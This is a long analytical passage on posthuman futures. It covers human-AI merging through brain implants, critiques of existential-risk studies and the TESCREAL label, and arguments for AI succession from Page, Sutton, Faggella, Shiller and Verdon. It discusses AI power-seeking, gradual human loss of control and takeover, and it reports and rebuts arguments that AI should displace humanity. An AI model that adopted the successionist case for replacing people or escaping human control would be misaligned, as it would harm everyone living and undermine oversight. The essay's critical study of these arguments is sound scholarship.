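The best rate for a person in this table has not quite tripled since 2017, and it would have to rise another hundred-thousandfold by about 2029 to meet Musk's hope. This shortfall hardly matters for patients, because an implant that matches a mouse gives them back most of what they had lost, but it matters a great deal for the argument about AI, because people with working hands can already use a mouse. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant lets him operate a computer, and any AI he uses runs on the computer, as it does for everyone else.

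Altman's company, Merge Labs, is at a much earlier stage. It came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its stated long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability ...". It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send and receive signals by methods such as ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. Observer quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI presents interfaces as a more natural way to use AI and promises to help with research, but does not claim that they would protect anyone from AI. Altman made that claim in his essay nine years earlier, but if the product takes decades, it would probably arrive long after he and his competitors expect superintelligence.

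### The claim that the merge has already begun

Altman avoided this timing problem in 2017 by saying that the merge had already begun a few years earlier. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He said a merge might take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". By 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

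Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has started, but wants people to stop it. In the *Nation* essay of July 2026, Torres describes students who have come to depend on chatbots for simple thinking and might experience losing them as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands, though they might all have been thinking of the same few people. Torres also counts AI companions, co-workers and musicians as steps towards a digital world, because each makes the next easier to accept.

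Torres nevertheless distinguishes technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity", such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would turn people into something else. Chatbots are hard to place in the second group. Torres predicts that they will lead to such technologies by habituating people, but the many people who resent AI in schools and music are some evidence against this. Altman's best case was a single team that looks after everyone, yet Torres writes that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that most people will be enslaved and then eliminated. Torres may be right that rich people would keep the benefits for themselves, but Altman did not predict this.

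Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, goes further in *We Are Already Post-Human* (2026). He takes the title claim from Hayles, the literary scholar whose use of "posthuman" Bostrom had found so different from his own. Hayles argues that humans were never self-contained. They would die without the bacteria in their gut, and advanced societies now depend in a similar way on computers that process information and share in decisions. If the computers all failed, food would not reach the shops and planes would not fly. Gardels infers that people are partway along a continuum towards the Singularity, which he describes as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines.

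Hayles's own statements give that inference less support than he suggests. She does describe strong symbiotic bonds between people and computational media in *The end of being human*. But when asked about her book *How We Became Posthuman* on the podcast Love & Philosophy, she said she had meant the title with "a healthy dose of irony" and called the idea that everyone had already become posthuman "a gross simplification". In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) likewise calls it facile to think that people used to be human and are now turning into posthumans through technology, and says this view is really transhumanism. If humans have always been entangled with other things, their entanglement with computers is not evidence that they are about to become a new kind of being.

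Most of these examples stretch the meaning of "merging". Depending on a machine is a much weaker relation than acting with it as one system. A hospital depends on the electricity grid but has not merged with it. Erler and Müller describe a common distinction between an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, and a tool such as a calculator, which does the sum for her. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot has used a tool, and has perhaps done a little less thinking herself.

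The best case for the wider usage comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if they always carry it, consult it without effort and trust its contents. Someone who relies on a phone in this way to remember every appointment may meet these conditions. But extending their memory does not make them any harder for a superintelligence to outwit.

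Altman's examples also weaken the case for merging as a remedy. Merging was supposed to keep people in control of AI, but he described algorithms that nobody fully understood steering what people did, felt and thought. He wrote that he found them very hard to resist, and that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it.

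## Criticism of the assumptions behind posthuman futures

Altman's hope that humans and machines could form one team presupposes that humans are already a team, as does much of the writing about humanity's potential. Critics have questioned this assumption, along with the moral theory, the history and the account of the mind that posthuman futures often rely on.

### Humanity as a single subject

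Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, asked who would live on if "humanity" survived. He imagined an asteroid due to hit Earth in six months, with a limited number of spacecraft as the only escape. He expected the seats to go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected, much as Cold War governments planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers first. Intelligent life from Earth would continue, as Bostrom's definition requires, even though nearly everyone would be dead.

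Højme draws on Theodor Adorno's view that no concept fully captures the things it covers, so a claim about all humanity will always leave out some humans. He also draws on Judith Butler, who calls a life grievable if its loss would count as a loss, and says that people without secure food, shelter or support become ungrievable. Højme thinks that concern for an abstract humanity can coexist with indifference to such people. He also objects to the arithmetic behind this concern, which he describes as the view that extinction is infinitely worse than the death of 99.9 percent of people. Parfit, his source, made the weaker claim that the difference between losing 99 percent and losing everyone is greater than the difference between losing 99 percent and losing nobody.

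The spacecraft example shows that a rescue can be unjust, but not that it isn't worth attempting. If 10,000 people can leave, choosing them unfairly is still better than saving no one, and a lottery would be better still. However, Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, ranks a lottery and an auction equally if the resulting fleets are equally likely to found a lasting colony. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb, so he could add fairness as a separate consideration. Højme suspects that this label is a ruse, because Bostrom elsewhere treats the rule as close to binding.

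Schuster and Woods made a related objection about genocide in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). Bostrom's 2002 paper classed genocide as terminal but local, and therefore not an existential risk. He wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His 2013 paper included a graph of world population on which, he noted, the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register. Schuster and Woods accept that Bostrom was not denying anyone's suffering, but they argue that genocide is existential in its aim, since the killers want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, including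 ecosystem collapse, economic crash and forced relocation.

Schuster and Woods also dispute Bostrom's complaint that scholars neglect extinction. Bostrom had found 900 papers on dung beetles in the Scopus database and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, they found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. In JSTOR, which covers more of the humanities, a search for "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. That is about half of all the results for "extinction", so it probably includes many papers that merely contain both words. The genocide figure is more significant, because risk researchers have drawn little on that scholarship.

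A defender of Bostrom can answer that extinction would destroy every people at once, so ranking it above genocide does not make genocide trivial. That seems right, but Bostrom's remark that humanity could recover from such events is true only of population size. Suppose one nation of 80 million people exterminated everyone else and then prospered for a billion years. Ninety-nine percent of humanity would be dead and thousands of languages lost, yet if only the potential of intelligent life counts, the main harm would be a delay. A better definition of existential risk could count the variety of peoples as part of what humanity stands to lose. Schuster himself says, in a summary for the Heidelberg research centre CAPAS, that Bostrom was right to ask for urgent study of these dangers.

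### An ideal that few people may share

The best-known criticism of the ethics of existential risk studies came from two researchers inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field had grown out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism includes the idea that posthuman lives could be much better than present ones. Under total utilitarianism, people should maximise the sum of well-being, so the more such lives there are, the better. Under strong longtermism, people ought, in at least some situations, to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the distant future. Anyone who accepts all three will see a huge posthuman population as an overwhelming moral priority. Cremer and Kemp presented this approach as an ideal type and did not claim that every author in the field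 accepts every part.

Cremer and Kemp argued that most people do not hold these views, and that relying on them alone is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is correct. In one survey they cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, a family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and only some of those philosophers are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 percent of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Because the survey covered only the association's members, it cannot show how many other people would agree with them, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledged was unknown.

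This criticism matters outside academia because the field is influential. Billionaires have funded much of the research, a report by the UN Secretary-General has used the term "existential risk", and Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister of the United Kingdom. If officials believe that trillions of future lives are at stake, they may accept emergency measures they would otherwise refuse. In the book version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) use the term "response risk" for the possibility that the field will recommend harmful measures.

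Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions that the techno-utopian approach combines. Some researchers would estimate how likely extinction and global catastrophe are. Whether extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are good would be separate subjects, and the public would have much more say over policy. This works well for estimating probabilities, since a virologist can study whether a virus could kill everyone without having any opinion about posthumans. It works less well for setting priorities. If one programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 and another lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one in 1,000, choosing between them requires comparing how bad the two outcomes are. Cremer and Kemp would give that choice to citizens, which is at least open about where the values come from, but it leaves out future people, who have the most to lose and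 cannot take part.

Defenders can also say that a small group with unusual values took up a neglected subject, and that people with ordinary values can use the results. The techno-utopian ideal does not always favour reckless action. Some technology leaders see AI as the next step on a predestined path into the cosmos, and suggest that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* argues that extinction could mean losing access to all of them, so even by that reasoning it is prudent to slow down until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century.

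Rough arithmetic supports this. If a billion galaxies are within reach, a century's delay loses a hundred of them, or one in ten million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point would make up for the loss. The same ethics would favour haste if delay exposed humanity to greater dangers, such as nuclear war. Small differences in factual assumptions can therefore reverse the recommendation, so Cremer and Kemp have good reason to object when a few like-minded people choose those assumptions.

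### Eugenics and the TESCREAL label

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres attacked a much wider set of movements, which they called TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want people to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how its members reason and make decisions, and effective altruists use evidence to look for ways to do the most good. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

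In a 2024 paper, they tried to explain why companies spend so much on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper's answer is that the ideas motivating much of this work have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. There is certainly a historical connection, as Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", supported eugenics for decades.

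*Against TESCREALISM* objects that this is a genetic fallacy, because if descent were enough, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. It adds that overlapping membership is a poor reason to condemn several movements together. Both points are sound, but an ancestor's belief does matter if the descendant still holds it. The founding paper of existential risk studies contains better evidence than Huxley's biography. In it, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the ways humanity might fail to become posthuman. He meant the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became less able, which was a central fear of the early eugenicists, though he thought the process much too slow to matter before other technologies made it irrelevant.

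Disability scholars have a related concern. *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, 2026) discusses a book of the same name that traces the legacies of eugenics in AI and describes AI systems as engines of discrimination. Posthuman futures can encourage people to judge lives by their capacities. In a conversation that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky said that once parents could have transhuman children, deliberately having an ordinary one would be like having "a very crippled child". Wanting a child to be free of pain or disease implies no contempt for people who have the disease, but Yudkowsky's comparison treats every unenhanced person as impaired. People who live well with disabilities have good reason to reject that standard.

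Twentieth-century eugenics also relied heavily on force. In the United States alone, authorities sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Most defenders of enhancement would leave the choice to individuals and parents, which is an important difference.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) extends the accusation to people who want to leave biology behind. In Torres's account, the older eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, while "digital eugenicists" want a new kind of being to replace humans. They might do this by uploading their own minds or by building AI systems that were never human. Torres contrasts them with the investor Peter Thiel, who wants a radically altered body but told an interviewer that he did not want "just a computer program that simulates me".

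The term "eugenics," when applied to posthuman futures, covers acts that raise very different moral questions. A woman who uploads her own mind mainly puts herself at risk. A company whose machines displaced everyone would impose that risk on people who had never agreed to it, which would be a grave wrong even if nobody involved believed the machines were superior. Using one term for both acts makes it harder to see that they differ in consent.

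In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label is useful for identifying premises shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Yet both believe, among other things that outsiders may not notice, that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who accepts one of the label's seven ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

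*The Stories We Govern By (2025)* partly supports this criticism. It compares the visions of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of accelerationists such as Andreessen, and of DAIR. MIRI presents AI as a threat to survival that calls for international coordination. The accelerationists see stagnation and regulation as the enemy, while DAIR rejects both stories and wants to redistribute power. Predictions based on the TESCREAL label about how its supposed members would vote on an AI treaty would often be wrong. However, the political disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen does not defend the premises they share.

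Brennan also argues that Torres mistakes strange thought experiments for plans. Philosophers regularly discuss repugnant cases and then ignore their own conclusions. Effective altruists are unusual because they sometimes act on theirs. Brennan concedes that this is the source of the danger, but finds little evidence that they have acted on the most alarming conclusions. Most of what Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising governments, is what any social movement does. This is a fair description of the record, but Cremer and Kemp are concerned about what people might do in an emergency, and ordinary behaviour in quiet years offers only limited reassurance.

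### What Yudkowsky and Soares want to save

Torres has accused Yudkowsky and Soares of deceiving their readers. Their 2025 book calls for a halt to work on superintelligence, arguing that it would kill everyone. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres writes that they are not opposed to building superintelligence and do not care whether our species goes extinct. The accusation depends on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which Homo sapiens dies out, and final extinction, in which it does so without leaving successors. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction.

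A 2024 MIRI report, which Torres quotes, supports part of this criticism. It says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Readers would probably not guess this from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Torres also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the report's condition or with a halt that could last for decades.

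Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the replacement wouldn't be better. He later said that if sacrificing all of humanity were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create godlike minds that cared about one another and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". Torres reports that Yudkowsky denies people face any such choice, but adds that he would make the trade-off "happily", a word not in the quotation. In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to keep having ordinary children, but he saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades.

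If everyone followed that suggestion, Homo sapiens would go extinct without anyone being killed. Torres is therefore right that Yudkowsky does not aim to preserve the species forever. There is less evidence about Soares, who did not make those remarks. His book with Yudkowsky says that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves open what they would think of a replacement that wasn't bleak.

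None of this shows indifference to the people now alive. Neither kind of extinction is defined by whether anyone dies violently, as four possible futures illustrate.

| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and then shuts down | Yes | Yes | About 8 billion |
| An AI kills everyone and goes on to flourish | Yes | No | About 8 billion |
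| People choose to become posthuman, and the last unmodified person dies of old age | Yes | No | None |
| Unmodified humans and posthumans live side by side | No | No | None |

Torres writes that our species dies out whether or not anyone can control superintelligence. That may be true, but for a person living through them, the second future would be considerably different from the third. Torres could reply that the third future is unlikely to be as voluntary as it sounds, because the last people to refuse would have to live among much more capable beings. This is a serious objection to the plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan's supporters don't mind people dying.

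Torres's better complaint is that people who support a halt deserve to know what would end it. Yudkowsky and Soares would lift it once researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, whereas Torres wants a permanent ban and thinks no such knowledge is possible. In support, Torres quotes Yampolskiy's comparison of permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and nobody has identified a law that rules out a reliably safe AI, though nobody has shown how to build one either. Torres can campaign alongside Yudkowsky and Soares for now, but they would be on opposite sides if the research succeeded.

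Transhumanists helped to create the field of AI safety, which is not suspicious in itself. Bostrom helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and published his paper on existential risk four years later. Someone who hopes for a posthuman future has all the usual reasons to fear a deadly AI, and also has reason to fear that it could prevent that future. Gleiberman, in a working paper on effective altruism, sees a strategy in which the movement turned transhumanist optimism into a concern with safety while continuing to advocate the same technologies. That is a reasonable description of what people did, but sincere worry about a technology they wanted would have led to the same behaviour.

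Other transhumanists think the worry about AI is misplaced. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism and considers managing existential risks essential to any future, but he calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate humanity unsupported nonsense. Transhumanists who disagree so sharply about the main danger are unlikely to share a hidden plan.

### Minds as software

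Uploading and digital successors also depend on a theory that Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, calls computationalism, the view that the mind is a computer and thinking is computation. He objects that intelligence and consciousness evolved in living bodies, and cites neuroscientists who doubt that a program could reproduce them on other hardware. This dispute is unresolved, and it is also unsettled whether a future made up of emulated minds would be valuable.

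Grba uses the same objection against the fear of superintelligence, where it is much less effective, because a machine does not have to feel anything to design a virus or take control of a bank. The usual argument is that a system may seek power as a means, since money, computers and freedom from interference may help it reach almost any goal. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but the argument does not require that. Theories of consciousness are of little help in predicting whether real systems will seek power, which is a question about their training and behaviour.

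He is more persuasive when he criticises writers who assume that human interests are compatible. He notes that the physicist Max Tegmark discusses giving future AI a "kindergarten ethics" without explaining how people whose interests conflict would agree on one. An engineer who made an AI obey instructions might still have to decide whose instructions it should obey.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for assumptions of this kind in academic papers. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records about AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They removed 45 duplicates, read the abstracts of the other 188 and selected 110 papers for full assessment. Of these, 81 met their criteria, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

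Bareis and colleagues report that many papers in their sample define AI through competition with humans, and that a considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. Authors often assume that such states will emerge as algorithms improve, without explaining how. Calculations of dates and probabilities are very common, and Bareis and colleagues think these create an appearance of precision. Hardly any paper discusses the chips, money and political support an advanced AI would need. One paper proposes building humanoid robots as "heirs" to carry on the best of the human species. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize.

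The review shows that some published arguments are careless, but it covers only part of the debate. It includes only English-language articles in the two databases, and it notes that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the discussion and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Its findings also depend on interpretation, and because it uses "many" or "few" instead of counts, a reader cannot tell whether a tendency appeared in 20 papers or 60.

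The review's account of longtermism is also contested. Bareis and colleagues describe longtermism as the belief that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people now living. Longtermists usually say that future and present lives matter equally, and that there could be far more future lives. The review also places Andreessen in the longtermist movement and says he helped bring existential risk into American policy, although *The Stories We Govern By* presents his vision as directly opposed to that of people who stress the risk.

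The search took place before the rapid AI progress of 2025 and 2026. Bareis and colleagues criticise the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam for its threatening name and doubt that success on such tests shows general ability. The best model scored 8 percent when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, and leading models have since scored several times as high. These higher scores make it harder to dismiss very capable AI as too remote for policymakers to consider, though exam results do not measure everything that matters and provide no evidence about whether an uploaded person would be conscious.

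### Whether progress has a direction

People who call posthumans the next step in evolution suggest that history is heading towards a particular destination. Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* shows how much that destination has varied by distinguishing libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman. Libertarians, such as the extropians of the 1990s, who made "boundless expansion" one of their principles, hoped for revolutionary change. Liberals expected gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement, with individual choice and wide access. Conservatives want to preserve intelligence and civilisation over the long term by reducing existential risk. They are conservative in the sense that they want to keep the future open, and they have little in common with the bioconservatives who oppose enhancement.

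These visions lead to different policies. A libertarian may want governments to leave AI developers alone, while someone who wants to safeguard civilisation may want governments to stop them. Appealing to the direction of progress cannot settle such a disagreement, because each side defines progress differently.

Ćirković does not claim that any outcome is inevitable, but he doubts that humanity can stay as it is. He was responding to the critic Adam Kirsch, whose book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) describes radical environmentalists and transhumanists as movements that look forward to a world without humans. Kirsch prefers a humanism that rejects both. Ćirković asks whether such a humanism would have to ban advanced AI research, and how it would deal with a fanatic who obtained weapons that already exist. These are good questions, but a society can address both dangers through inspections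 and better police work as well as by turning to posthumans.

He also argues that new forms of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still exist, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He says that most living transhumanists regard human extinction as neither necessary nor desirable, though he cites no survey. His examples refute the idea that evolution always replaces the old with the new, but they are less reassuring about how humans would fare. Many of the oxygen-intolerant organisms now live in mud, deep water or the guts of animals, and our closest relatives, including the Neanderthals, disappeared after Homo sapiens spread into their territory. Surviving in a small part of a posthuman world would be better than extinction, but it might still be a great loss.

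Critical posthumanists reject the idea that posthumans are the next stage of human development. Højme contrasts Bostrom's view with that of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who sees the posthuman as a "qualitative shift" in how people understand what they have in common, rather than a goal for humanity to reach. Donna Haraway had earlier used the cyborg, in *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), to question the borders between humans, animals and machines. She did not present it as an upgrade, and she acknowledged that cyborgs had come out of military research. On this view, people are already hybrids, and being one does not make anyone safe. A person with a pacemaker, for example, depends on surgeons, battery makers and software as well as on her own heart.

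*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of Schuster and Woods's book, applies a similar idea to security. They argue that living bodies are always precarious and dependent on others, and that Bostrom's posthumans are supposed to enjoy everything in human life except this condition. Schuster and Woods would prefer to strengthen care, public institutions and collective decision-making. They object to Persson and Savulescu's moral enhancement because it tries to improve voters instead of democracy. In their first chapter, they trace the logic of genocide to attempts to solve existential risk once and for all and to fix a controllable definition of the human.

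That warning applies to compulsory changes in human nature, but much less to other permanent solutions. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people, without changing human nature. Schuster and Woods admit that their philosophy alone will not stop a catastrophe, and they credit care, cooperation and technology with making recent disasters survivable. These would help in most pandemics, but if an engineered virus spread for weeks before anyone fell ill and then killed nearly everyone it infected, few people might be left to provide care.

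## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Elon Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told him the end of the human species would be acceptable, a view that critics of posthuman futures usually have to infer. Musk described the conversation, which reportedly took place in 2015, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. He told the court that OpenAI exists because of this remark.

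Musk had reasons to tell the story that way. He was accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying a charitable mission, and that mission seemed nobler if Google had looked dangerous in 2015. As Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had left because he could not have total control, and had sued to damage a competitor. But Tegmark had described a debate of this kind between Musk and Page in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), years before the lawsuit. In the passages quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Page's view is more hopeful than in Musk's testimony. Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He expects that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free, which someone could believe without being indifferent to eight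 billion deaths.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer popularised the charge of "speciesism" in his criticism of how people treat animals. A speciesist gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The charge would be fair against someone who tormented a conscious machine because it was made of silicon. It does not support replacing humanity, because giving equal weight to equal interests protects humans too. People who object to factory farming on these grounds do not think that animals should replace humans. To argue for replacement, Page would need a further claim, such as that AI's interests are greater, that its rule is inevitable, or that humans have a duty to give way to it. Defenders of successionism, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch named, have made all of these claims.

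### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, the method of training a system through rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. Truthdig quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument.

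1. No single authority speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI, or humans augmented by it, will succeed present humanity. He placed this in a history of the universe in which dust gathered into stars, planets formed around them, life arose on a planet, and life is now producing designed beings. Animals and people copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas the makers of a designed mind can understand it and change it on purpose, and such a mind could design others. Sutton thought people should be proud of starting this transition.

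The four steps concern who will hold power, not whether the result is good. David Hume warned about this move from what is to what ought to be. Everyone now alive will die, but that is no reason to close hospitals. Similarly, the fact that the Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years would not excuse a person who did so this century.

If an AI takeover is inevitable, trying to stop it wastes effort that could go into making it gentle. In an essay quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil went further. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence". But even an inevitable event may be worth delaying. A thirty-year delay would let most people now over fifty live out their lives.

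A better argument that succession is inevitable does not assume that anyone wants it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball that gives his views, not the company's, describes a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong reason to stop managing it, and so do its competitors' owners. People could lose control of the economy this way without a war or anyone deciding that they should.

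Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, does not welcome this. His example describes what owners would do under present rules, and laws already stop companies from doing many profitable things, such as employing children. A law could require human directors with real authority. It is uncertain whether governments could enforce such a law everywhere, but that doesn't make the outcome he describes inevitable.

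### Whether better minds should take over

The entrepreneur Dan Faggella wants AI developers to aim for what he calls a worthy successor. In a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". His reasons concern value. For most of the history of life, nothing on Earth could fall in love or make a joke. If an early worm could have frozen life at its own level, nearly everything people now care about would never have existed, and the worm would not have known what was lost. There may be goods as far beyond humans as jokes are beyond worms, and a greater mind might find them. According to Wired, Faggella wants a successor to be conscious and able to keep developing new kinds of experience. Kulveit quotes him complaining more bluntly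 on Twitter about the prospect of "dumb apes forever".

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Truthdig also quotes, has made a more precise argument. He thinks people may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose, including ones that would make the beings' lives better than human lives. Both would draw on the same resources, so he concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to beings who would get more out of them.

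This argument is hard to reject for anyone who cares only about the total amount of welfare. But the conflict over resources is smaller than it looks if the successors can live in space. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so successors who left the whole planet to humans would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and an even smaller share of their total energy if they reached other stars.

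Shiller could reply that he was writing about a nearer future in which everyone shares one planet, or that one part in two billion would still support a great many excellent lives. The first reply supports waiting until there is more room. The second proves too much, because the same reasoning would require a family to give up its home to any strangers who would enjoy it slightly more.

A different weakness of the comparison with the worm is that evolution can remove abilities as well as add them. Tapeworms descend from animals that had guts and could move in search of food, and they are extremely successful without either. A successor shaped by competition could also lose abilities, like the space-colonising replicators in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

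Even if Faggella is right about value, it doesn't follow that anyone should hand over power now. On the assumptions most favorable to his side, a good, conscious successor is worth 100 units and everything else, including all human life, is worth nothing. If a handover today has a 10 percent chance of producing such a successor, it is worth 10 units. If fifty years of research would raise the chance to 50 percent, a later handover is worth 50 units, reduced in proportion to the risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime. Handing over today would be the better choice only if that risk exceeded 80 percent. Waiting would be a mistake if the research made no progress, but someone who expects no progress should also doubt that a successor built today would turn out well.

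The most obvious way to fail is to build a successor that has no experiences. According to Wired, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned at Faggella's symposium that without understanding consciousness, people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't. There is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. A language model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. If everyone relied on such descriptions and they were false, the machines could go on producing them after humanity had died out, with no one left to notice the mistake. A successor could also be conscious and miserable, which would be worse than an empty world.

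### Verdon on the direction of physics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, is the leading thinker of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible. In notes that Kulveit quotes, he argues from thermodynamics, building on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Roughly, matter that receives energy from outside can arrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to entropy, and that people should help this process along.

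This argument is partly sensible, because living things and economies have to capture energy to survive, and richer societies, which use more of it, have mostly been better places to live. Verdon also argues that human bodies are poorly adapted to other planets, so some other form of life will have to settle them.

But the physics gives no reason to prefer minds to other ways of producing heat. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates it back into space as heat, and would do so even if nothing lived here. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, or one six-thousandth of that amount. Painting the Sahara black would add far more heat than civilisation does, and nobody thinks that would be a moral achievement. Verdon's advice is also unnecessary if physics makes this future inevitable. If people can slow it down, they have to decide whether they should, and they can't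 derive the answer from thermodynamics.

Supporters of e/acc give different answers about whether they want humans replaced. Truthdig quotes the investor Garry Tan denying it and an issue of the movement's newsletter calling human flourishing a core value. Another issue says e/acc "isn't human-centric", and Verdon agreed in 2022 that the consciousness he hopes to preserve need not be human. The article suggests that the friendlier statements may be marketing. They could also be sincere, since a person can value human flourishing without thinking that only humans count. The slogans don't answer the important question of whether such a person would give up human flourishing if it conflicted with something else they value.

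### Children and heirs

Sutton also relies on Moravec's comparison of intelligent machines to children. Kulveit quotes him as saying that people do not treat their children as machines to be controlled, but guide and teach them and then let them grow into their own beings. He thinks AI will be no different. The comparison works well as an argument against cruelty. Parents who demanded lifelong obedience would wrong their children, and if AI systems have interests, keeping them as servants forever may wrong them too.

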